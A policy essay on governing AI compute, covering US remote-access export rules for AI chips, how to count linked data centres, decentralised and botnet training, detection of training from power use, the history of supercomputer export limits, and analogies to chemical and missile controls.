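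**Supercomputer.** This definition covers only systems that fit within about 1,200 cubic metres, the size of a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high. When a commenter asked what "closely coupled compute cores" meant in a note to the definition, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that supercomputers typically have thousands of cores in one location, joined by a fast network, and that computers connected over the internet across long distances would not qualify. BIS also said that the note imposes no requirement of its own, so it is mainly the volume limit that excludes computers at separate sites. Two halls of 60 petaflops each, a mile apart, are not a supercomputer even if a dedicated cable joins them.

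The speed limits are also a poor measure of AI hardware, because they are set for 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, while developers train mostly in 16 or 8 bits. Nvidia removed nearly all the 64-bit capacity from its B300, so a cluster of B300s reaches the 32-bit limit first, at about 2,700 chips. Together those chips do over four times as much 8-bit arithmetic as the 1,500 H100s that reach the 64-bit limit.

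Executive Order 14110 defined a computing cluster partly by its network. The machines had to be in a single data centre and "transitively connected" by links of more than 100 gigabits per second. "Transitively" means that if machine A has a fast link to B and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even without a direct link. The order didn't specify a number format or exclude zero-skipping, so the number of H100s needed to qualify varies fourfold depending on how their performance is counted. In September 2024, BIS proposed but never finalised a reporting rule that would have excluded zero-skipping, raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement of a single data centre.

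Under the order's wording, a company with 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in each of two data centres would not have had to report a cluster, however fast the connection between them. It would still have had to report a model trained across both with more than 10²⁶ operations, because a threshold based on total operations applies wherever the machines are.

### The remote-access rule

For years BIS treated computing power as a service outside its rules. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

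The November 2026 rule requires a licence for chips bound for a data centre that supplies Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP, but it does not regulate the renting of computing power itself. It covers data centres anywhere in the world and treats a company as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese. The same rule applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case and calls the control "a logical extension" of the existing ban on shipping chips to such companies.

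The rule also applies after the sale. If a data centre bought its chips for European customers and later gives Chinese customers access above the limit, its owner or operator must get a licence. A centre that was already above the limit has until 17 February 2027. Morrison Foerster adds that exporters cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content, so mounting the chips in a foreign-made server does not exempt them.

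BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses products or videos for users of shops and social networks. The exemption depends on purpose, but the same GPUs can train a recommender one month and a language model the next, and companies such as ByteDance develop both. An exporter cannot tell from the hardware which system a customer will train, so applying the exemption will depend on what the customer declares and what the data centre operator can check.

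The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. This requirement applies even to a single chip, so BIS can examine many projects in those countries without first deciding whether several data centres are linked.

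The limit of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 758 Nvidia H200s. At 40 per cent of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they could perform

758 × (989.5 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × 31,536,000 ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year.

That is just under the EU threshold, and enough to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about four months. But a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, would take 53 years. One data centre at the limit would therefore be useful to a Chinese developer but would not bring it close to the frontier.

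It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. A B300 has a TPP of 60,000 because of its fast 4-bit mode, so 200 of them are enough. For a developer who trains in 8 bits, those 200 chips are only two thirds as fast as 758 H200s, so in this case TPP makes the rule stricter for the newer hardware.

### What "linked" must mean

A Chinese developer with access to 50 data centres, each just under the limit, would have frontier-scale computing power. The rule therefore adds up the TPP of "linked data centers", which need only a digital connection to count as linked. Morrison Foerster describe these as sites that pool their resources, balance work and copy each other's data so that they operate as one.

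A minimum network speed would be easier to apply, but low-communication training makes it almost useless. INTELLECT-1's groups compressed each update to about 10 gigabytes and sent one about every 38 minutes. Averaged over the run, that is well under 100 megabits per second, less than a thousandth of the executive order's threshold. A threshold low enough to cover such traffic would count nearly every data centre with an internet connection as part of the same cluster.

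BIS's test of how the sites work together avoids this problem but can be read too broadly or too narrowly. Large cloud companies routinely copy customers' data to another city and move work between sites when one is busy, so a broad reading could treat all of a company's data centres as one. A narrow reading would require sites to do all three things in the definition. Two data centres that train the same model but never balance workloads might then count separately, which would defeat the purpose of adding them up.

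It would be better to define the link between sites by how the customer uses them. Two sites would count together if they worked on the same training run or served the same model for the same corporate group, whatever the speed of the connection. Sites that only stored each other's backups would not. The weakness of this test is that a data-centre operator may not know what its customers are running.

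An operator does know how many chips it has rented to each customer, though. Suppose it rents a Chinese company 200 H200s at each of five sites. The total is 1,000 chips, or 15.8 million TPP, which the operator can work out from its contracts without examining network traffic. BIS could require operators to add up each customer's chips across all their sites and presume that the sites are linked, unless the operator shows that the customer uses them separately. This rule would sometimes cover a company that runs unrelated services in different countries, but a licence application could resolve those cases.

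Adding up chips rented from different operators is harder. Kryś and colleagues argue that a training run split among several cloud providers will be difficult to detect unless the providers share information. Operators can't be expected to know their competitors' contracts, so only an authority that received reports from every operator could calculate the total.

The rule is also not entirely clear about whose access counts. BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in some places and for "companies" in others. If ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 H200s in one building, the building supplies 15.8 million TPP to Chinese companies but only 1.6 million to any one of them. Counting the total makes sense if BIS wants to limit China's overall computing power. Counting by corporate group is better for preventing large training runs, since ten firms with separate projects don't have a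 cluster of 1,000 chips. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and it should settle this question before it adjusts the number.

### Company networks and volunteer networks

A large company, a group of volunteers and a criminal with a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) differ in how much compute they can assemble and in whom a regulator can hold responsible. Arguments about multi-site training often treat them as versions of the same problem. Kryś and colleagues call multi-site training by a company "distributed" and by volunteers "decentralised".

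OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, mainly to get enough electricity. The largest training runs of 2025 already needed well over 100 megawatts, and forecasts for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more, which few places can supply. Companies can connect distant sites through unused optical fibre, which is plentiful in the United States. Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt training network of about two dozen sites and found it feasible.

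Training that a company spreads across its own sites causes few problems for enforcement, because the company is known, its buildings are visible and it buys its chips through ordinary channels. Laws that count total operations apply just as they would at one site. But a definition of a cluster that requires a single building excludes this training, and as more companies spread their largest runs over several sites, it will miss the projects that governments most want to know about.

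"Volunteer" is a slightly misleading word for the second group, because each contributor to Covenant-72B needed eight B200s, a server that costs several hundred thousand dollars. Investors had put around $145 million into the start-ups in this field by mid-2025, according to Kryś and colleagues. The start-ups still choose the data, write the software and publish the model, so a regulator has an organisation to deal with.

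Some decentralised training projects want to remove the central coordinator. In a true peer-to-peer network, the machines would assign tasks to one another, check each other's work cryptographically and replace members that dropped out. Kryś and colleagues found that nobody had yet fully achieved this. If somebody builds such a network, a law such as the EU AI Act could still set duties for a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but the Commission might find no provider responsible for notifying it and no operator it could order to stop. That would be a serious loss of leverage, though governments could still act against the owners of the larger groups of chips, who are fairly easy to find as long as each contributor needs a server full of data-centre GPUs.

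### Could a botnet train a large model?

A botnet operator needs no investors or licence and is already breaking the law, so a compute threshold adds little deterrence. The risk depends on whether hijacked home computers could train a model at all.

Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers for simulations of proteins, gives an idea of the scale. At its peak in 2020 it had about 280,000 GPUs and passed 10¹⁸ operations per second, with GPUs providing around 94 per cent of the total. Running at that speed for a year, it would complete

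10¹⁸ × 31,536,000 ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

about three times the EU threshold. Kryś and colleagues warn against applying this figure directly to AI, because training is a very different workload. If a botnet of the same size managed a tenth of it, the total would be 3.2 × 10²⁴, close to what DeepSeek used for V3. Newer gaming cards are also several times faster than those of 2020. Raw arithmetic therefore doesn't rule out a botnet.

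Memory is a much tighter limit. At 16 bytes per parameter, a typical gaming card with 8 gigabytes can train a model of only about 500 million parameters. Using 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model that small would take about 1,000 trillion tokens, nearly 70 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The model's improvement would slow to almost nothing long before training ended.

A model with 70 billion parameters would have to be divided among about 140 of these cards. Every token would pass from card to card, and the corrections would return the same way. Each transfer takes about 16 kilobytes per token in each direction, so a card with a home upload speed of 20 megabits per second could handle about 76 tokens a second. Eight H100s in an ordinary cluster, at 40 per cent of peak, process about 7,500. The botnet's 2,000 groups of 140 cards would together match about 160 H100s, roughly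 a fifth of the remote-access limit.

Researchers are finding ways to compress these transfers, so the bandwidth limit may become less severe. Reliability would remain a problem, because people turn off their computers, start games and notice when a fan runs all night. If each machine has a 1 per cent chance of dropping out in any hour, all 140 machines in a group will last the hour only about a quarter of the time (0.99¹⁴⁰ ≈ 0.24). The operator would need many spare machines and would have to keep 280,000 owners from noticing for a year.

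Large botnets have also consisted mostly of devices poorly suited to training AI models. Mirai, one of the best known, controlled about 600,000 devices at its peak in 2016, mainly cameras and home routers with no GPU. A botnet might be able to run existing small models, but it is not a plausible way to train a large one with present methods. Regulators should worry far more about moderate numbers of data-centre chips at unregistered sites.

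### Detecting training from a data centre's power supply

Spreading a training run over many sites removes the single large building that a satellite could find, but the chips still use electricity. Two papers from autumn 2026 tested whether an inspector could detect training from their power use.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers a known data centre whose operator claims to be doing inference, which means running finished models for users. During training, the chips draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, and in a large cluster this cycle repeats about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle, because users' requests arrive at irregular times. The inspector puts a meter, which the operator does not control, on the building's power supply and looks for the training cycle.

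The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method for tracking a signal as its frequency changes, which is used in sonar and the search for gravitational waves. In their simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter has to take at least two readings a second.

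They also simulated eight kinds of disguise. The most effective escaped detection in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs that used this disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run. In small training experiments, the disguise also raised the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 per cent. A developer who had to use two or three times as many chips would lose much of the benefit of evading the rule.

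An inspector watching 1,000 honest data centres would get about 2,900 false alarms a day if the false-alarm rate were 1 per cent per five-minute observation. At 0.1 per cent per day, the inspector would get about one a day, which is few enough to investigate.

All of these results come from simulated power readings. Kimpson and colleagues assumed that one run accounts for 90 per cent of the AI workload's peak power, and they also chose the size of the fluctuations caused by inference. Other workloads with a similar cycle also set off the detector, so an alarm justifies a closer inspection but doesn't prove that training occurred. The obvious next experiment is to test such a meter at a real data centre with many GPUs.

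### Finding small sites from the electricity grid

Inspectors can meter only the data centres they know about. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) looks for unknown ones, starting with sites of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered. Parshall estimates that each chip uses about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the rest of the server, so 16 chips use about 16 kilowatts. Cooling adds about 60 per cent, for a total of 26 kilowatts. An average American household uses 1.2 kilowatts, so the site draws about as much power as 20 homes.

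Such a load would stand out on a household meter, so it could be hidden only at commercial or industrial sites. Parshall estimates that 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average. Most are busy by day and quiet at night, so their average load is about half their peak. A training site runs around the clock, so its average load is close to its peak.

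Very few ordinary buildings have such a flat profile. Parshall looked at buildings that average more than 50 kilowatts. In a typical month, average power exceeded 90 per cent of the peak in 6 of the 796 buildings with real meter data, and in almost none of those in a national model of the building stock. If the metered share held for all of the roughly 492,000 buildings of that size in the model, inspectors would have about 3,700 ordinary buildings to check. These figures don't cover buildings that average between 25 and 50 kilowatts, a range that includes the 16-chip site.

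Grid companies can also look for the load from further away. The United States has about 200,000 feeder lines, which carry power from local substations to customers. A 16-chip site would account for about 1 per cent of the peak load on one of a feeder's three wires. With meters at several points, a company can subtract known loads from the total and examine what is left. In data from the Caltech campus, a 26-kilowatt load switching on would show as a jump five to seven times the typical background noise, even during the day.

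Utilities already do something similar to catch electricity thieves. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that there were some 4,000 sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 H100s with cooling. BC Hydro, the province's power company, compared readings from about 9,000 devices and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. Sacramento's utility used to flag customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, far less than any of the sites Parshall describes. These cases are better evidence than a simulation, but a company that pays for its electricity would not leave the gap in the utility's accounts that theft does.

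For the training sites that would not stand out in the readings, Parshall calculates how many premises inspectors would have to visit to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site in a network. In many scenarios, the number is around 30,000 a year, about as many inspections as the American workplace-safety agency carries out. Inspectors are more likely to find at least one site when the network is larger. If they have a 5 per cent chance of finding any one site, they have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one out of 50.

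A very large training run is harder to conceal at a single site. Parshall calculates that 10²⁷ operations in two years would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, while satellites can readily find facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak speed, the run would need twice as many, making it even harder to conceal.

Parshall assumes that inspectors have already verified all declared data centres, and leaves out sites that generate their own power. The estimates also depend on how much spreading a run over small sites slows it down, which nobody has measured at frontier scale. Parshall uses a simulator from Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (May 2026), which concludes that the criteria for registering clusters should include memory as well as speed.

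The legal obstacles may be harder to overcome than the technical ones. About 85 per cent of commercial meters in the United States already record electricity use every hour or every 15 minutes, often enough for most of Parshall's analysis. But roughly 3,000 utilities hold the data, and a government would need legal authority to collect it and to enter the buildings it flagged. That authority should be easier to get because American courts protect businesses less than homes against such searches, and a site of this size is very unlikely to be in a home.

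## Earlier export limits on computer speed

Clusters of ordinary computers defeated one set of American export controls long before developers trained AI models across several sites. From the 1980s, the United States restricted exports of its fastest computers to keep them from foreign nuclear-weapons designers, codebreakers and submarine hunters. Officials replaced their measure of speed twice and raised the limit many times. In January 2001 the Defense Department concluded that controls on computer hardware no longer worked.

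### Lists of features

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, a committee that coordinated what its members would sell to the Soviet bloc. Early export rules described a computer by its parts. One Cold War list covered any digital computer that had one or more of these features, among others:

- circuits for floating-point arithmetic
- more than 0.6 million bits (75 kilobytes) of internal memory
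- external storage that transferred more than 0.7 million bits per second
- a tape drive that held more than 800 bits per inch on each track
- a screen with a light gun, a pointing device of the time

A further paragraph covered almost any other programmable computer that could store more than 512 characters. An exporter could need a licence because of a tape drive, and officials had many numerical limits to update whenever the technology improved.

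Until the mid-1980s, American companies needed approval to sell nearly any computer to a communist country (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, *Building on the Basics*, 1995). Personal computers made this impractical, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted the requirement for a first group of them, including the IBM PC-XT.

The United States and Japan had made a separate agreement on the fastest machines in 1984. They worked from a list of about ten supercomputers and added new ones that exceeded 100 million floating-point operations per second. The United States didn't publish the terms, and manufacturers came to see its licensing decisions as arbitrary. In December 1988 the Commerce Department proposed a public limit of 160 million, the peak speed of the Cray-1 supercomputer.

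### Composite theoretical performance

CoCom adopted a common measure in June 1990. Composite theoretical performance (CTP) rates a whole computer in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The 2001 edition of *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the US control list, gives the full calculation. In simplified form, the exporter first scores each computing element, which is roughly an arithmetic unit, and then combines the scores:

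TP = R × (1/3 + W/96)

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

R is the element's speed and W is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A 64-bit operation counts in full, a 32-bit one as two thirds and a 16-bit one as half. Under TPP, the present measure for AI chips, a 16-bit operation counts only a quarter as much as a 64-bit one.

The factors C₂ to Cₙ allow for the speed a computer loses when its elements work together. If the elements share memory, each factor is 0.75, so a computer with four elements of 2,000 MTOPS scores 2,000 + 3 × 0.75 × 2,000 = 6,500. If the elements have separate memories, the factor falls as the number of elements grows, to 0.30 beyond the 256th, and slow links reduce it further. A computer with 300 such elements of 100 MTOPS each and fast links scores about 14,300, less than half the simple total of 30,000.

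A note to the formula barred exporters from adding up elements connected by a local area network. Three hundred office computers on such a network therefore had no combined score, however much computing they could do together.

### Adjusted peak performance

CoCom dissolved in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement took over its work two years later. In December 2005 its members approved a new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), according to McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress. The United States adopted it in 2006. APP counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers with at least 64 bits, and gives different weights to two types of processor:

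APP = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors

The speeds are in teraflops (trillions of operations per second), and the result is in weighted teraflops (WT). A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, as Cray's supercomputers did. In September 2008, *Category 4* set the limit at 0.75 WT.

Take a computer with 200 ordinary processors that run at 3 gigahertz and do four 64-bit operations per cycle. Each processor's speed is 4 × 3 × 10⁹ = 1.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, or 0.012 teraflops. The computer's APP is

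0.3 × 200 × 0.012 = 0.72 WT,

just under the limit. With vector processors of the same speed it would score 0.9 × 200 × 0.012 = 2.16 WT, nearly three times the limit. The weights presumably reflect how much closer vector machines came to their peak speed on difficult simulations. Vector machines also had few civilian buyers, so a strict limit on them cost the industry little.

APP kept the exclusion for computers on a local network. It would also be useless for controlling AI chips, because it counts only 64-bit operations and developers train models with much shorter numbers. An accelerator with no 64-bit arithmetic would score zero. Nvidia's H100 does about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, which gives it an APP of about 20 WT at the lower weight. The newer B300 has almost no 64-bit hardware and would score only about 0.4 WT, below the 2008 limit, although it is far faster than the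 H100 at AI work.

### How far the limits rose

The table shows the main limit in MTOPS from 1991 to 2002. The first two figures defined a supercomputer. From 1996, the limit is the level above which civilian buyers in a group of countries including China, Russia and India needed a licence. Military buyers in those countries faced a lower limit until August 2000. The values up to 1994 come from Goodman and colleagues. Those for 1996 and August 2000 come from *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress. The January 2001 figure comes from the White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001), and the rest come from McLoughlin and Fergusson.

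| Agreed, adopted or announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Multiple of previous limit | Multiple of 1991 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | | 1 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 | 36 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 | 63 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 | 103 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 | 144 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 | 436 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 | 974 |

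On average, the limit doubled about once a year. The switch to APP raised it again. The new limit of 0.75 WT allowed an ordinary computer to perform 2.5 trillion operations a second, several times what 190,000 MTOPS had allowed. By 2018 the limit was 29 WT.

Officials still struggled to keep up. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before shipping computers above a certain speed, and made the President wait six months before raising that level. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days. As a result, a notification level of 28,000 MTOPS, announced in August 2000, took effect on 26 February 2001, and a level of 85,000 was due to replace it 22 days later, on 20 March.

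### Commodity processors and clusters

Faster mass-market processors drove most of these increases. In August 2000 the best of them scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and the industry expected to sell eight-processor servers scoring 26,000 early the next year. The administration set its limit just above that score, at 28,000. In the White House's *Telephone Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta* (2001), a Commerce Department official described the next limit, 85,000, as equal to 32 Pentium III processors. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000, so many of them would have needed a licence under the 1996 limit.

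The export limits lost leverage. They covered fast desktop computers, but manufacturers sold millions of these machines through so many shops and dealers that no agency could trace where they went.

The administration sometimes overestimated the market. It justified the 190,000 limit partly by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would soon be widely available. IT World Canada reported that GAO later surveyed ten companies and found only one, Unisys, with such a machine.

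Clusters were harder to control. By May 1999, people had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the August 2000 limit. GAO pictured clusters at Clemson University in South Carolina and at a research centre in India, one of the restricted countries. Connecting the computers added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost, and much of the software was free.

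Clusters were imperfect substitutes for supercomputers. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, found that commodity clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that running a cluster was harder than building one, because its operators had to do many tasks by hand. Some military problems were also hard to divide into parts that separate computers could work on at the same time. For most uses, though, a government that could not buy a supercomputer could now build an adequate cluster.

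The exclusion for local networks left a gap in the rules, but closing it would have achieved little. A buyer could order ordinary computers from several dealers and connect them after delivery, so no exporter shipped the cluster itself.

### What GAO and the Defense Department concluded

In December 2000 GAO called the control system ineffective because it restricted single machines and could not stop countries from linking uncontrolled ones. GAO also considered MTOPS outdated. The measure depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored the time it took to fetch data from memory. The same weakness later let Nvidia design the H20. Experts who met in 1997 found that a computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two.

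GAO collected 12 alternatives without endorsing any. For example, officials could count processors, use a standard benchmark, control networking equipment, or measure the bandwidth between processor and memory. Most of the alternatives did not address clusters.

In January 2001, Deputy Defense Secretary Rudy DeLeon told reporters that "computer hardware controls are no longer effective." The White House named clusters as the most important challenge and said it would prefer to remove most controls on hardware. It could not remove them alone, because the 1997 law required limits in MTOPS. It therefore raised the limit to 85,000, the level the Defense Department thought fairly unskilled people could reach by networking uncontrolled computers. Congress kept the law, and in 2003 the House of Representatives rejected a repeal by 217 votes to 207.

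GAO agreed that the controls were failing but did not think the government had shown that hardware was uncontrollable. In Senate testimony titled *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, Westin (2001) reported that defence officials could not support their claim that the restricted countries had the expertise to build clusters of any speed. The Defence Department estimated that those countries would need almost another year to reach 85,000 MTOPS with clusters, so the new limit gave them access to that speed early. Computers below the limit could run all but four of 194 known military applications.

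The old rules had also stopped some sales. Between February 1998 and September 2000, exporters gave notice of 3,764 planned shipments. The Commerce Department asked for licence applications in 204 cases and did not approve 165 of them, although some of those were merely incomplete. This is evidence that the rules restrained some buyers, but GAO could not tell whether they had slowed any weapons programme.

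### The Goodman–Wolcott test

Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart had proposed a way to judge such limits in their 1995 study, which the Commerce and Defense Departments sponsored. They argued that a control on fast computers makes sense only if three premises hold:

1. Important military problems require fast computers.
2. Countries of concern have the scientific and military means to work on those problems.
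3. Governments can effectively control the computers.

They derived a range of defensible limits from these premises. The lower bound is the speed of the best computer a country of concern can get despite the limits, by buying machines whose sale nobody can control or by building its own. The upper bound is the speed required for the least demanding important military use above that level. If no important military use requires more speed than the lower bound, no limit is defensible.

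Goodman and colleagues asked engineers and military specialists for the smallest computer that would do each job. In mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of research and design uses needed at least about 7,000, and another group, which included battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, needed at least about 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 would therefore have passed the test, and in January 1996 the government chose 7,000 for civilian buyers.

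The same study expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. On that forecast, the lower bound would exceed the limit of 7,000 within two years, yet the government kept that limit until 1999. Goodman and colleagues had recommended a review at least once a year. Their forecast was too low, partly because they gave little attention to clusters, which reached more than 64,000 by 1999.

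The computing power needed for military work can also fall. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray computer rated at 958 MTOPS, so by 1995 export controls could no longer deny another country enough computing power for similar work, though that country would still have needed the factories to build the aircraft. Better software slowly reduces the computing power needed for a given problem.

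In a 1998 sequel, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer judged hardware controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They found many military uses for fast computers, but few that were at once extremely important, likely to interest a hostile country and impossible without computers whose export could be controlled.

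The test is useful mainly because it can show that no limit will work. Its estimates of military need are less reliable, because an engineer used to a large computer may not know how well a smaller one would do. In 2000 the government applied only half of the test. It estimated what it could not control but made little effort to find out which military applications the new limits would make available. Its August report to Congress discussed only 22 of the 172 military applications known to run on computers below 28,000 MTOPS.

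### Applying the test to AI chips

AI chips are easier to control than the processors of the 1990s. Dozens of companies made personal computers, whereas TSMC makes most advanced AI chips outside China and a few companies supply their high-bandwidth memory. But there are far more AI chips than there were supercomputers. Industry experts told GAO that the world market for traditional vector supercomputers was about 300 a year, few enough for governments to insist on 24-hour surveillance of a machine or an audit of everything it ran. Nvidia alone now supplies millions of AI chips a year, too many to supervise individually.

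Mass-market products are also reaching the limits again, as the RTX 4090 and some Intel server processors show. If ordinary computers keep getting faster, BIS will have to choose, as its predecessors did, between raising the limit and trying to license consumer goods.

Uncontrolled parts are a poorer substitute now than they were in 2000 because AI training takes so many chips. In 2000, about 20 of the fastest mass-market processors added up to 70,000 MTOPS, before any losses from connecting them. Training a frontier AI model takes tens of thousands of the best accelerators, and someone has to buy them all even if low-communication training allows them to be at different sites.

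Compute requirements also change much faster in AI. The amount needed to match the frontier keeps rising, while the amount needed for any fixed capability falls far faster than the slow decline Goodman and colleagues described.

The result of the test therefore depends on what the United States wants to prevent. Suppose it wants to deny China a particular capability. A tenth of Huawei's 2026 output, running at 20 per cent of peak speed, could match the estimated training compute of Grok 4 in about 11 months. A determined Chinese project could thus use at least that much compute, and a chip limit can pass the test only if the capability requires more.

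If the aim is to keep American developers ahead, the test is too strict. It covers whether a country can do a job at all, but a lead depends on how much more computing power one side has. Goodman and colleagues recognised that the United States also benefits when adversaries get technology later and at greater cost, but their upper and lower bounds don't measure this benefit.

How much smuggling matters also depends on the aim of the controls. In the 1990s a Russian nuclear-weapons laboratory obtained 16 IBM computers in breach of American rules, and even a few machines could be useful to its weapons designers. Sixteen smuggled H100s would make no difference to a race between frontier laboratories, but they could run a dangerous model that somebody else had trained.

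When the Defense Department gave up on controlling hardware exports in 2001, it proposed to protect military software instead. A reporter asked why software would be easier to control, since it can cross a border more easily than computers can. Officials replied that they meant specialised weapons software, most of which was based on classified data and already tightly controlled. The closest equivalent in AI is a company's unreleased model weights, which a government could require the company to guard. Guarding weights would not work for open-weight models, because their weights are already public.

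## How chemical, nuclear, missile and encryption rules define what they control

The computer speed limits of the 1990s failed partly because buyers could combine machines that were each below the limit. Officials who control chemicals, missiles, nuclear equipment and encryption have also had to deal with substitutes, and most of them use definitions that don't depend on a single performance figure.

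### Toxic chemicals and their purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose rather than by a list. In the text published by the OPCW, which implements the convention, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the types and quantities must fit those purposes. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. For example, it allows a waterworks to store tonnes of chlorine but makes chlorine a chemical weapon if an army fills shells with it.

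The treaty also has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. A poison that isn't on the schedules is still illegal as a weapon, but inspectors don't routinely look for it.

The Novichok nerve agents, reportedly developed by Soviet scientists, were missing from the schedules for more than twenty years. In March 2018 an attacker used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The general purpose criterion already made the agent a chemical weapon, so the attack was a violation without any amendment to the treaty. But *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle 2022) reports that the OPCW's scientific advisers could find no verifiable data on the agents' toxicity, medical treatment or detection.

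The United States, Canada and the Netherlands then proposed adding two broad families of molecules to Schedule 1, the strictest list. Each family had four variable parts with up to ten carbon atoms apiece, which allowed about 300 billion structures, not counting ring-shaped variants. Critics, including Russia, objected that some of these chemicals might not be very toxic. Russia's proposal allowed only one or two carbon atoms in each part and covered seven chemicals from the same two families.

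The treaty's members adopted both proposals in November 2019, after Russia dropped one disputed group of chemicals. The Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* explains that the changes made the listed agents subject to the treaty's most stringent declaration requirements. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). About ten weeks later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that the list did not include, although it covered 300 billion molecules. The agent combined features of two newly listed groups but belonged to neither.

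The general purpose criterion covered that agent too, but it did little to establish who was responsible. Britain and 44 other states put formal questions to Russia in October 2021. Kelle says Russia replied with a long compilation of documents that did not address the questions. The other states could have requested a challenge inspection, the treaty's strongest tool for checking compliance, but chose not to escalate. A rule based on purpose depends on inspection or intelligence, because two people can hold the same chemical for different reasons.

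A rule on AI chips could borrow the phrase about types and quantities, which gives inspectors something they can check. Suppose a company orders 2,000 H100s and says it will run a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights for 5,000 simultaneous users. One H100 can serve about 295 of those users before it reaches its compute limit, so 17 chips would be enough in theory. Even if the company needed ten times as many, its stated use would account for only 170 of the 2,000 chips.

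A cloud company would be much harder to assess, because it can truthfully say that it doesn't know what its customers will run. Governments also agree that poisoning people is a prohibited purpose, but they have no comparable agreement about training a general-purpose model. The same training run can produce a model that is useful for both medical research and cyberattacks.

### Trading range for payload

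The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal agreement among 35 countries to limit exports of missiles that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Members normally refuse to export items in its strictest category, which covers complete rockets, cruise missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres.

A missile flies further with a lighter warhead. Under the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), governments therefore have to consider how far a buyer could trade payload for range. Take a rocket with 3,000 kilograms of propellant, an empty mass of 1,700 kilograms and an exhaust speed u of 2,000 metres per second. Ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the burn, its final speed and range are

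v = u × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

range ≈ v² ÷ g

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. With an 800-kilogram warhead, the rocket reaches 1,577 metres per second and flies about 253 kilometres. With a 500-kilogram warhead, it reaches 1,720 metres per second and flies about 302 kilometres. The maker could advertise a 250-kilometre missile, but it would belong in the strictest category.

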